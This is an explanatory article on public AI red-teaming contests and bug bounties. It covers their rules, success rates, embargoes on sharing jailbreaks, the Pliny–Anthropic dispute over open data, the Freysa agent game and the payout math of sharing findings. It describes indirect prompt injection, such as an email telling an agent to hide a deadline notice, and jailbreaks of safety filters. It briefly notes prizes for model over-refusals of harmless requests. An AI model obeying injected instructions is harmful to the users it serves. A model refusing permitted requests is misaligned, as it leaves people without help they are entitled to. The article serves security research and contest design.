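# Collusion, sharing and withholding of findings in prize-based AI red-teaming competitions

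## What are prize-based AI red-teaming competitions, and what do they measure?

In an AI red-teaming competition, participants win prizes for making an AI system break its rules. The term "red teaming" comes from military planning and computer security, where it means attacking one's own side's defences to find the weak points. Since 2023, AI developers, security companies and government institutes have opened part of this work to the public. They put up a prize pool, give anyone who registers access to a set of models, and collect the attacks that work. Developers use the attacks to fix their models, and organisers compare models by the number of successful attacks.

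Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or indirect prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim of an attack hidden in material that an AI agent (a model that can use tools, run code or operate a browser on someone's behalf) reads while working. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email is a fake marketing message that instructs the agent to mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the summary looks complete and the user misses the deadline.

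### From registration to payment

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, runs many of the best-documented contests on a website called the Arena. One was the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, which ran in March and April 2025 with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as a sponsor. Its rules allowed each participant to register only once. Gray Swan's general terms for the Arena also require participants to be at least 18 and to grant the company and its partners an irrevocable licence to use and share whatever they submit.

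She then chooses a target behaviour, a specific forbidden action or output that the organisers ask participants to elicit. The 2025 list included pulling sensitive information out of a secured database and getting an agent to make an unauthorised transaction. New behaviours came out on Saturdays, in four waves. She also chooses a model, but the Arena shows only pseudonyms, and trying to unmask a model can lead to disqualification. In a later Gray Swan contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues drew the pseudonyms at random for each participant and listed them alphabetically, so the model selected by default differed from person to person.

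In that later contest, each chat counted as an attempt, and it was judged only if the participant asked, which made it a submission. Participants could read the agent's reply, change their attack and try again before asking for judging, so they could often tell that an attack had worked before any organiser knew of it. The platform kept a record of attacks that were never submitted, but these were among a great many unscored conversations.

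Software judges submissions first. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model graded the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks. The organisers based the pass mark of 7 on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Automatic judges make mistakes, and in the 2025 challenge participants could appeal to human experts at UK AISI and its American counterpart if they thought the software had wrongly rejected an attack. If the experts accepted the attack, its original submission time counted.

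An accepted success is called a break. Each participant can score one break per model and target behaviour, so the number of breaks is not the number of flaws. A participant who finds five different ways to make the same model perform the same forbidden action scores one break, while five participants who all use the same trick score five.

Participants earn prize money for successful breaks, and the formulas used in 2025 rewarded volume, speed and being first. Gray Swan paid out only to participants who had earned at least $100 in total and carried smaller sums over to later contests. Most people don't earn a living this way. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, who took on more than 1,000 Arena challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 a challenge.

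### What an attack success rate counts

Organisers usually summarise a contest with an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. After removing exact repeats, Dziemian and colleagues had 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, which gives a success rate of 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission. They report the per-chat rate, which ranges from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

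The gap was even wider in HackAPrompt, the first large-scale contest of this kind. In *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) found that 83.2% of the prompts competitors formally submitted worked, against 7.7% of those they tried in the practice interface. The models were the same, but competitors had tested their prompts first and submitted the good ones, so the higher figure reflects their selection far more than it reflects the models.

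Another measure is whether any attempt succeeded against a given scenario. A model can have a very low success rate per attempt and still be broken eventually in most scenarios. For a company worried about a patient attacker, this measure matters more than the success rate per attempt.

Contest success rates also depend on participants' knowledge and skill. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which a real attacker seldom would. That knowledge can raise the success rate, but limited skill can lower it. OpenAI later built a replica of the same arena and set GPT-Red, an automated attacker, against its GPT-5.1 model. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026),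 GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers had succeeded on a small share. A low contest rate therefore shows that the participants submitted few working attacks in the time and for the prize money available, not that few exist.

### Open contests, bug bounties and private exercises

Public competitions differ from standing bug bounties, another way of paying outsiders to find flaws. A bug bounty normally has no closing date, and anyone who reports a qualifying flaw can claim a reward without having to outrank others on a leaderboard. A competition has a deadline and a limited prize pool, so one participant's gain often reduces another's share.

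Gray Swan also runs vetted private exercises, in which the organiser picks the testers. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that participants in its private arenas sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes work on models without their safeguards, whereas all models on the public Arena have safeguards in place. When the Arena launched, Gray Swan (2024) argued for open contests on the grounds that professional testers cannot predict what the public will do with a released model. An open contest lets in people no recruiter would have thought of, such as the lawyer from Melbourne who was the top performer on the original Arena.

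Companies use names such as "bug bounty" loosely. Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, describes a three-week contest with a prize pool as a "public bug bounty". Whether a program has a deadline, a shared prize pool and a ranking matters more than its name, because these affect what a participant gains by submitting a finding today or next week, or by sharing it with a friend.

### From HackAPrompt to Indirect Prompt Injection Black

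HackAPrompt set ten challenges in which competitors, alone or in teams of up to four, had to make one of three models print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key. These outputs were harmless, and a program could check them. The organisers thought their prompts were robust, but competitors solved nine of the challenges within the first few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis as input.

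Gray Swan's first championship, in September 2024, moved to harmful outputs and to 25 models. In Microsoft's contest that winter, participants attacked specific defences against indirect prompt injection to help improve them (Microsoft, *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, 2025). Gray Swan's agent challenge followed in 2025 and drew 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 breaks, according to totals published a month after it closed (Gray Swan, 2025). The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena opened late in 2025.

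| Contest | When | Prize pool | Models | Attempts | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | 2023 | $37,500 | 3 | over 600,000 prompts | Schulhoff and colleagues |
| Jailbreaking Championship | Sept–Oct 2024 | $40,000 | 25 | 100,000 | Gray Swan |
| Agent Red-Teaming Challenge | Mar–Apr 2025 | $171,800 | 22 | 1.8 million | Gray Swan |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, first edition | late 2025 | $40,000 | 13 | 271,588 | Dziemian and colleagues |
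| Indirect Prompt Injection Black | Oct–Nov 2026 | $300,000 | – | – | Kahn |

Prize money has grown more steadily than participation. HackAPrompt drew over 2,800 people, the 2024 championship drew 631, and the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena drew 464. The Arena's participants were more active, though, making about 585 attempts each, compared with roughly 160 each in the 2024 championship. Gray Swan (2026) counts more than 23,000 red-teamers in its community, but that figure gives little indication of how many compete seriously in any one event. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack the leading models has shrunk because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did.

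Indirect Prompt Injection Black opened on 20 October 2026, with Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors and new scenarios each week until 2 November. Gray Swan's *Latest News* page advertises the "largest-ever prize pool", and it is the largest among the contests in the table. Little about the rules is public. Kahn reports that a human must steer each AI agent under test, and that anyone caught ignoring an agent that does things it shouldn't is disqualified from this contest and barred from future ones. Neither Gray Swan nor the sponsors appear to have published results by the start of December 2026.

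CrowdStrike (2026), a security vendor, also announced a $100,000 challenge in August in which players manipulate agents that a fictional adversary has turned into weapons. The challenge seems meant more to teach defenders than to measure any particular model.

### Who uses the results, and for what

The sponsors are often the companies whose models are under attack. After the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. UK AISI and CAISI (the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) received the full dataset.

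Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how competition results reach a model's public safety record. Its outside evaluations include figures from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Reflection says had run six times between the end of 2025 and August 2026. Reflection also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, an automated attacker whose training drew on techniques from the Arena. A participant's attack can therefore keep affecting other models' scores long after the contest ends. Beam was also a target in Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which Reflection co-sponsored, but the report contains no results from it.

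These users want different things from a contest. A developer mostly wants to learn about new flaws quickly, needs only one good copy of each attack, and cares little who found it. CAISI has a related interest. It explains in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that fixed tests become outdated as attackers adapt, and that it will use the contest's attack strategies to improve its own measurements.

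CAISI also wants a fair comparison, so that people choosing between models can see how their risks differ. This is much harder to achieve, because each model has to face about the same effort from about equally skilled people. Most models in the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had between 130 and 160 different attackers. But participants could switch freely between models, and Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Models at 0.5% and 8.5% would probably still rank in the same order under more equal conditions, but two models half a percentage point apart might switch places.

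The third aim is to measure change over time, but the recurring contests make this harder by changing the test between editions. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios and the latest models for every edition to keep the test current. If the success rate falls from one edition to the next, the models may have improved, the scenarios may have become harder, or the best attackers may not have taken part. Fredrikson recalled that in 2024 clever red-teamers could usually jailbreak even the better-defended models within about a day, and he credits the developers with substantial progress since. He is probably right, but the participants and the task also changed over those two years.

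### Fair prizes and reliable information

Integrity in these contests can mean fair prizes or reliable information, and a contest can have one without the other. Prizes are fair when the money goes to the people who earned it under the published rules. For the information to be reliable, the attacks and success rates that organisers collect must give an accurate picture of the models.

Suppose a participant shares a working attack with a friend during the contest, which the 2025 rules forbade, and both submit it and win prize money. The prizes are unfair, since the friend took a share without doing any work. The developer loses nothing: it still learns about the flaw and can easily ignore the second copy. But the results are less useful for comparing models, because one model has an extra recorded break that required no new discovery.

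Or suppose a participant finds an attack late in a small contest and withholds it because she expects a larger prize pool next month. She isn't cheating, because the 2025 rules didn't require participants to submit attacks, and everyone who wins money deserves it. But the developer leaves the flaw in place for another month, and the model looks safer in the results table than it is.

Repairing one kind of integrity can also damage the other. An organiser who catches someone with two accounts has good reason to take back the prize money. But if the organiser also deletes that person's submissions from the dataset, the record of a genuine flaw may be lost even though the attack still works.

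## What do competition rules say about sharing findings?

Competition rules usually forbid participants from sharing a working attack with a rival while the contest is running, though the definition of a rival varies. Some organisers let participants discuss their attacks once submissions close, while others never allow it.

The 2025 agent challenge had no provision for teams. Gray Swan required all submissions to stay private until 6 May 2025, 30 days after the event. It set the same 30-day period for *Dangerous Reasoning*, for the weekly practice series *Proving Ground* and for the *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), a hacking contest it ran with the training company Hack The Box.

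Microsoft (2024) set looser rules for LLMail-Inject, its contest built around a simulated email assistant. Teams could have up to five members, and the rules placed no embargo on what they published.

OpenAI's 2025 challenge on gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download, ran on the data science site Kaggle. Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* (2025) reported that each team could have at most five people and make one submission. One team kept a copy of the competition page, *Red-Teaming Challenge* by Sculley, Marks and Howard (2025), in its code repository. According to that copy, each finding had to stay in a private dataset until the deadline, and timestamps decided who had been first.

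Bounties on dangerous biological information have the strictest terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, model answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and Cyber Security News (2026) reports that collaborators must sign one too. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lets participants reveal very little beyond the programme's existence and their membership in it.

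In the table, a dash means that the terms described here don't cover the point.

| Contest or bounty | Who may cooperate | What must stay secret | Until when | AI tools and automation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's agent challenge, 2025 | No teams; one account each | All submissions | 30 days after the end | Handmade attacks only | Disqualification |
| Gray Swan's Proving Ground, 2025 | No teams; one account each | All submissions | 30 days after the end | AI may help write attacks; no scripted sending | Disqualification |
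| Gray Swan's Machine-in-the-Middle, 2025 | No teams; one account each | Working attacks | 30 days after the end | AI agents are part of the contest | Disqualification, bans from later events |
| Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | Teams of 1–5; no harmful collusion between teams | – | – | Entry by program allowed, "automated system" banned | Disqualification; possible ban and claim for damages |
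| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b challenge on Kaggle, 2025 | Teams of up to 5 | Findings | Submission deadline | Encouraged | – |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty, 2026 | Collaborators who have signed the NDA | Prompts, answers, findings, communications | No end date given | – | – |
| Anthropic's safety bounty, 2026 | – | Jailbreaks (even fixed ones), test questions, other participants' names | Until Anthropic consents | – | – |

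In July 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.5 programme an ongoing private one, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak (one that works across many different questions) from $25,000 to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Participants still sign an NDA. The programme has no closing date from which to count an embargo, so if OpenAI ever wants participants to publish, it will have to choose a date some other way.

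### Teams and tools

LLMail-Inject allowed five people to register as one team and pool everything they knew. Microsoft paid a team's whole prize to one nominated member and left the team to divide it. The rules of the agent challenge required participants to work separately.

The LLMail-Inject rules limited each person to one team and banned collusion that "harms the integrity of the challenge", but they didn't ban all contact between teams. Microsoft gave no examples of harmful collusion. Teams could probably have helped each other use the website, but probably couldn't have swapped emails that had solved a level, since a team's score depended on which levels it had solved and how early.

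Its rules on automation were less clear. Participants could send entries through a programming interface, at up to one a minute per team, yet the official rules prohibited "any automated system". The ban looks like standard wording for prize draws, since the same document also forbids buying votes, even though a scoring formula decided the winners. A team that used the interface as instructed was surely within the rules, but it is unclear from the text whether teams were also allowed to use a program to write the emails.

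Rules about tools affect the sharing of findings because a tool can contain what its author has discovered, such as a list of attack templates. In their Kaggle hackathon, Sculley and colleagues kept findings private but recommended that teams put their tools in a public repository. Code was an optional part of the score, and the top mark was for a package "widely adopted during hackathon". A team could earn that mark only by releasing its tool to rivals during the competition.

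Gray Swan allowed more help from AI as 2025 went on. In the spring, participants in the agent challenge had to craft every submission by hand. By August, participants in the Proving Ground could use AI tools to help write attacks as long as they sent each message themselves, and in November's Machine-in-the-Middle contest they could direct coding agents. Gray Swan allowed agents in that contest because it was meant to measure how much AI helps a hacker, so the rule may not carry over to other events.

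### Grey areas

None of these rules defines how much of an attack a participant must reveal for it to count as sharing. Suppose she tells a friend that a model is easier to jailbreak with role-play than with argument. Role-play is a well-known technique, and she hasn't shown him a submission, so the wording of the agent challenge would seem to allow the remark. The Arena's general rules are broader, and forbid participants to "discuss or share jailbreaks" until Gray Swan has awarded all the prizes, unless a challenge has its own terms. If she also describes the role, the setting and her wording of the request, she has shared the finding, even if her friend types the prompt himself. A workable test would be whether he still has to discover anything.

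The agent challenge rule also covers only "submissions", so read literally it leaves out a working attack that a competitor hasn't submitted yet. Its heading, "No Sharing Breaks", makes it clear enough that the rule is meant to cover such attacks. It's less clear whether the rule covers failed attempts, because telling a friend which ten ideas didn't work reveals no break but may save him a day. Anthropic's rule bars disclosing jailbreaks "outside of the Program" but doesn't mention what two accepted participants may tell each other.

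Gray Swan directs participants to its official server on Discord, a group chat service, for technical support, briefings and community discussion. The rules don't exempt what people write there. Asking about a broken page is plainly fine, but asking why the software judge rejected an attack is less clearly allowed, because a useful answer may require the attack's text. A hint on the official server is fairer than a private message because everyone who reads the server can see it, but it also means that more people's later findings are no longer independent.

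The end of an embargo can be unclear too. In the Proving Ground, new tasks appear every Wednesday and latecomers can still complete old ones. Submissions must stay private until 30 days after "the event" ends, but the rules don't specify whether the event is one week's set of tasks or the whole series.

Copying an attack from the internet can affect the results in much the same way as sharing between participants. On Kaggle, a straight duplicate of a known vulnerability scored 0 out of 10 for novelty, but novelty was one of five criteria, so the duplicate could still earn points for severity or reproducibility. The agent challenge had no novelty test for breaks. Rewriting a published prompt for a new target probably counted as crafting it by hand, but pasting it in unchanged hardly did. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for each "novel" universal jailbreak, but the programme also aims to give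 people a legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. Anthropic doesn't say whether someone who reports another person's published attack would be paid.

Whether a participant can sell one finding to two programmes depends largely on the order in which she submits it. If she finds an attack in OpenAI's biology bounty and it also works in the Arena, her NDA forbids her from submitting it there. Gray Swan's terms also rule it out, because entrants warrant that they know of no conflicting contract and aren't disclosing anyone's confidential information without authorisation.

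She has more options if she submits to the Arena first. Gray Swan has a licence to her submission but doesn't claim to own it, so she could submit the attack to a bounty programme after the embargo. Reporting it to another company during the embargo would break the letter of the privacy rule, even if that company were the one able to fix the flaw. By the time the embargo ends, though, the company may have received the attack from Gray Swan and may no longer consider it novel.

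### How long secrecy is useful

Organisers need secrecy only until the competition is over and the prizes are settled. Until then, it keeps the evidence independent. If 20 participants find the same weakness separately, rather than 19 copying one, the organisers learn that it is easy to find and not just that it exists. Secrecy also keeps the prizes fair. The agent challenge divided part of its prize money equally among all breaks, so every copied break would have reduced the value of the others. Publishing findings afterwards can harm these aims only if the next contest includes the same models, because readers would have a head start.

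Developers need longer to fix what participants find. The agent challenge embargo ran from the end of the event, so an attack submitted on the opening day stayed private for 59 days and one submitted on the last day for 30. A month may be long enough to block a particular prompt with a filter but too short to retrain a model against the technique behind it. A longer embargo would have achieved less for gpt-oss-20b, because OpenAI can't repair copies people have already downloaded, and those people can add their own defences only if they know about the attack.

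The risk of misuse can justify much longer secrecy. Anthropic asks its bounty participants for jailbreaks that extract detailed answers to harmful biological questions, and a leaked universal jailbreak could help someone get many such answers. Some risk remains after the flaw is fixed, because a variation may get past the fix or the original may work on another company's model. This is a good argument for Anthropic's ban on disclosing even resolved jailbreaks.

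But the ban also stops a participant from warning the other company without Anthropic's consent. The argument is much weaker for a contest with a harmless target, such as making a simulated assistant send an email. Microsoft reserved the right to publish LLMail-Inject entries on a website and in a dataset.

### Pliny, Anthropic and the case for openness

The best-known argument over publication began in February 2025, when Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of its model Claude. New filters, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), were meant to protect the model against universal jailbreaks. The demonstration had eight levels, all about chemical weapons, and the challenge was to beat every level with a single jailbreak.

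Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for publishing his prompts, was one of the people who tried. He said in the Latent Space podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025) that the page stopped showing him new questions about four levels in, and that when he resubmitted his old output, the judge accepted it for each remaining level. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* also reported an interface bug that let Pliny and others advance without jailbreaking the model. Anthropic fixed the bug, announced that nobody had won yet and invited people to continue.

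Pliny, back at the first level, asked what he would gain from starting again and whether Anthropic would publish the data it was collecting for free from the community. He refused to take part unless it did. Anthropic then added a bounty, which he recalls as $20,000 or $30,000, but he still did not take part. By his account, Anthropic never released the data.

He argues mainly that developers don't have enough researchers to explore all the ways a model can fail, so they rely on outsiders, who improve faster if they can study one another's attempts. He also thinks that people who contribute to a dataset deserve to see what they have produced together.

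Publication would also let outsiders check the result. The Decoder (2025) reports that participants sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. According to the same article, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced on 9 February that one participant had passed all eight levels but nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Those conclusions depend partly on an automatic judge, and Pliny complains that it often accepted bad answers and rejected good ones. Unless the messages are published, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much this affected the result.

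Anthropic had an obvious reason for caution, since the messages that beat a filter on chemical weapons are the ones most useful to somebody who wants the forbidden answers. That reason is weaker for the failed messages, which presumably make up most of the 300,000. A company could release those, or the judge's scores with the dangerous text removed. Pliny accepts delayed publication, so his position is compatible with an embargo like Gray Swan's but not with an agreement that never expires.

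Pliny has got his terms elsewhere. He ran a track for the organisers of HackAPrompt on the condition that the dataset be open, and he says they published it. His colleague John V admits that their group is less strict about contract work. They push for open data, but they will accept a confidential contract if refusing would mean losing access to the newest systems.

Anthropic, by contrast, moved toward stricter terms. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a bounty that would run until 18 May 2025 and required researchers to apply. Anthropic's 2026 programme requires an NDA, which binds only the people who sign it. In 2026 Pliny published what he claimed was a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reported that Anthropic disputed that his examples showed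 a real jailbreak. If strict terms keep people like him out of a programme, the developer may learn of their findings only when everyone else does.

Many participants also want openness because it brings them credit, which organisers can give without releasing every attack. Microsoft offered winning teams the chance to co-author a research paper. On Kaggle, prize-winning teams presented their work at a symposium, as one winner, ndurner, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. The Proving Ground gives participants a public profile that records their successes. Anthropic's participants can mention only that they were selected, which may impress an employer but doesn't show what they found.

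### Freysa, a contest in the open

Freysa, a game that opened on 22 November 2024, dropped most of this secrecy. Players paid in cryptocurrency to send messages to an AI agent that controlled a prize pool and was told never to release it. Whoever persuaded the agent to transfer the money kept it. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, counted 195 participants and 482 messages, and by the end a message cost $444.36. He valued the prize at around $45,000, while The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) put it at about $47,000.

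Anyone could inspect the agent's instructions and source code, which Willison, who is sceptical of contests built around a hidden prompt, counted in Freysa's favour. The evidence that the attempts were also public is weaker. Starlog claims that the blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can quietly edit, recorded every query, payment and decision. Willison recovered what he thought was the winning conversation by digging through the website's code. A determined player could therefore read at least some of the messages, but this doesn't confirm that all of them were on the blockchain.

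The winner lost little from openness because a successful message triggered the payment and ended the game, so nobody could copy it to claim a second prize. In the Arena, publishing a working attack during the contest would let every reader use it to claim a prize.

Freysa's openness makes its results hard to interpret. One success in 482 messages is a rate of about 0.2%, but if later players could read earlier messages, the attempts weren't independent. The last player may have been more skilled than the others, or may have had more failures to learn from.

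## When does sharing a finding pay?

Whether a participant gains by sharing a working attack depends on the contest's prize formula. Two people who swap attacks earn more under some formulas and less under others, and under several the result depends on how many people already have the attack. The examples below assume that copying takes no time and ignore the risk of disqualification. Unless a source is named, the calculations are the author's own, based on the published prize rules.

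### Equal pay for every break

Gray Swan split the $171,800 for its 2025 agent challenge into five kinds of prize.

| Prize | Total | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards for most breaks | $86,000 | Top 40 in each of waves 1 and 2, top 60 in wave 3, top 100 overall; speed broke ties |
| Proportional pools | $45,000 | Everyone with breaks, in three pools of $15,000 |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | The first person to break one model on every target behaviour in a wave, $300 each |
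| Over-refusals (harmless requests that a model refused) | $10,000 | The 20 people who submitted the most, $500 each |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | The first 50 new users to score a break, $100 each |

In a proportional pool, every break pays the same amount. Gray Swan gave the example of a $15,000 pool with 3,000 breaks, each worth $5. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 of those breaks, with no overlap, and so earn $500 each. If they swap everything, each has 200 breaks, the total rises to 3,200, and a break is worth about $4.69. Ana and Ben now earn $937.50 each. The other participants' 2,800 breaks earn $13,125 instead of $14,000, and the $875 difference goes to Ana and Ben.

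Even giving an attack away costs little. If Ana gives Ben an attack that earns him one break and gets nothing back, she loses 17 cents and he gains $4.83, nearly all of it from the other participants. An attack that works on all 22 models in the contest could earn him 22 breaks on a single target behaviour, worth about $106, and would cost Ana less than $4. Swapping equal numbers of breaks raises a participant's income from the pool as long as she has fewer than half of all the breaks in it, as practically everyone does in a contest of this size.

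Only the first 15,000 breaks in each pool counted, so a counted break was always worth at least $1. The contest reported 62,000 breaks in total, an average of over 20,000 per pool. If that total used the same definition of a break as the prize rules, many breaks paid only $1 and late ones paid nothing, so a swap early in the wave would have been worth more than the same swap near the end.

The $100 minimum payout can also make sharing pay. At $1 a break, a participant with 60 breaks and no other prizes has to wait for a later contest to collect her $60. If she swaps breaks with someone in the same position, each has $120 and gets paid now.

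The newcomer prize made giving an attack to a friend even more attractive. A friend who had never broken a model could win $100 with one working attack if he was among the first 50, and that $100 was enough to meet the payout minimum. The prize was presumably meant to attract new people, but a single copied attack earned far more from it than from the proportional pool.

### Points that fall as more teams succeed

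LLMail-Inject had 40 levels, each a different combination of scenario, model and defence. Under Microsoft's published scoring rules, the first team to solve a level got a base score of 40,000 points. Each later team's base score was 5% lower than the previous team's, down to a floor of 30,000, which applied from the seventh team onwards. Every solving team's score was then multiplied by 0.85 once for each team that had solved the level, including itself.

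The only team to solve a level gets 40,000 × 0.85 = 34,000 points. If a second team solves it, the first team's score falls to 28,900 and the second team gets 38,000 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 27,455.

Suppose Ana's team and Ben's team have each solved a level that nobody else has, and each has 34,000 points for it. If they swap solutions, each team gets 28,900 points for its own level and 27,455 for the other's, which raises its total by 66% to 56,355. If Ana's team gives its solution away and gets nothing back, its score drops by 15% to 28,900, whereas it would lose almost nothing by doing the same in a proportional pool.

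Trading a rare solution for a common one is less attractive. If Ana's team trades a solution that no other team has for one that ten teams already have, it loses 5,100 points on the first level and gains only 5,020 on the second.

The reward for speed does little to discourage sharing, because a team can submit first and share afterwards without losing its place in the order. The same is true of the bonus in an earlier contest, a capture-the-flag event at the machine-learning security conference SaTML. According to SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Scoring rules, start time of the Evaluation phase, and other information* (2024), the first team to break a defence received a 20% bonus on the base score. The team kept this bonus whether or not it then helped others. By contrast, the factor of 0.85 in the LLMail-Inject formula does discourage sharing, because it reduces the first solver's score every time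 another team succeeds.

### A general test

Write f(n) for what each person earns from a finding when n people hold it. Ana and Ben have one finding each, and n people, including its owner, hold each of the two. Before a swap, Ana earns f(n). Afterwards she has two findings, each with n + 1 holders, and earns 2f(n + 1). The swap pays if

2f(n + 1) > f(n).

A swap pays unless one more holder cuts everyone's pay for that finding by at least half. In the proportional pool, an extra holder barely changes the payment for a break, so a swap nearly doubles what the two findings earn. LLMail-Inject's 15% cut is also far too small to make a fair swap unprofitable.

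The test assumes that the two findings are equally common and equally valuable. If they aren't, Ana has to compare what she loses on her own finding with what she gains on Ben's, as in the example with ten teams.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups. If three people each contribute one finding and all three submit everything, each person's reward changes from f(n) to 3f(n + 2). A formula can therefore make sharing unprofitable for two people but profitable for a larger group, so an organiser has to check both cases.

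### Audit contests and shared bugs

For years, smart-contract audit contests have used payout formulas designed to discourage copying. A smart contract is a blockchain program that often controls money. Before launch, its owners may invite the public to search it for bugs in return for shares of a fixed pot. *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* (Drastic Watermelon, 2025) traces the usual formula to Code4rena, a platform that let people register anonymously. The formula was meant to stop them from reporting the same bug from several accounts.

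When n people report a bug, each gets 0.9^(n−1)/n of its points. They split the points equally, and the total shrinks by a tenth for each extra person. A sole finder gets 1 point (multiplied by a constant for serious bugs), two finders get 0.45 each, three get 0.27 and four get about 0.18.

If Ana and Ben swap bugs that nobody else has found, each goes from 1 point to 2 × 0.45 = 0.9, a loss of 10%. But if one other person already has each bug, each goes from 0.45 to 2 × 0.27 = 0.54, a gain of 20%. The gain gets larger as the bugs get more common, because Ana and Ben were already sharing the points with other finders, and swapping gives each of them two shares instead of one.

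CodeHawks' *Payouts* gives an example in which three auditors split a $30,000 pot. Auditors A and B have each found one serious bug that nobody else has, and they earn about $11,850 and $12,655 in total. If they shared these bugs with each other, A would lose about $200 and B about $149. Auditor C, who isn't involved in the sharing, would gain about $349, because payouts are proportional to points and sharing reduces the total number of points.

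Someone who dominates the contest is an exception, as a past award table in Code4rena's *Historical info* shows. In an audit of a project called Numoen, two people each received $5,285 for a medium-risk bug that no one else had found. One of them also had the only high-risk bug and held about 59% of all the points. If they had swapped their medium-risk bugs, the smaller earner would have ended up with about $4,430 in total. The larger earner would have gained about $215 overall, because the swap would have reduced the number of points in the contest and made all his other points worth more. But he would have had to pay his partner more than he gained to make up for the loss, so the two still had no profitable deal.

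The next table shows how each person's points change when two people swap equally common findings. It leaves out bonuses and any change in the value of a point.

| Points per holder | Nobody else has either finding | One other person has each | Two others have each | Three others have each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount per finding | +100% | +100% | +100% | +100% |
| Equal split, 1/n | 0% | +33% | +50% | +60% |
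| 0.9^(n−1)/n | −10% | +20% | +35% | +44% |
| 0.85^(n−1)/n | −15% | +13% | +28% | +36% |
| Halved for each extra holder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Code4rena's *Awarding* now uses a factor of 0.85 instead of 0.9. People who swap unique bugs therefore lose more money, but those who swap common bugs still gain. To remove that gain, the factor would have to fall to 0.75 when one other person already has each bug, and closer to 0.5 when the bugs are very common.

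Cantina's documentation gives a different formula, under which each of n holders gets the full points divided by 1 + 0.8(n − 1). Two people who swapped unique bugs would then gain 11%. But its worked examples, 4.5 points each for two finders of a ten-point bug and 2.7 each for three, fit the 0.9 formula, under which the same two people would lose 10%. Participants therefore can't tell from the documentation whether sharing a unique bug would raise their payout.

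Whether sharing pays also depends on what the contest counts as the same finding. CodeHawks treats two reports as duplicates if they describe the same root cause. In LLMail-Inject, a level's points fell whenever another team solved it, even with a completely different attack. That rule is much easier to check automatically, but it gives teams no extra reward for inventing a new attack.

### Teams that declare themselves

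A secondary aim of Code4rena's scoring is to encourage people to form teams, and the formula does so for unique bugs. If Ana and Ben register as a team and submit each of their two unique bugs once, they earn 2 points in total, the same as they would separately. Secretly swapping the bugs under the 0.85 formula would earn them a total of 1.7.

For common bugs, two finders can earn more by entering separately than as a team. Suppose Ana, Ben and one outsider each find the same bug independently. As a team, Ana and Ben count as one of two holders and get 0.425 points, but as separate entrants they get 0.24 each, or 0.48 together. They would do best to team up for rare bugs and enter separately for common ones. Registering as a team prevents them from claiming separate shares for common bugs, since repeat submissions from one account or team count as one, according to Code4rena's *Judging criteria*.

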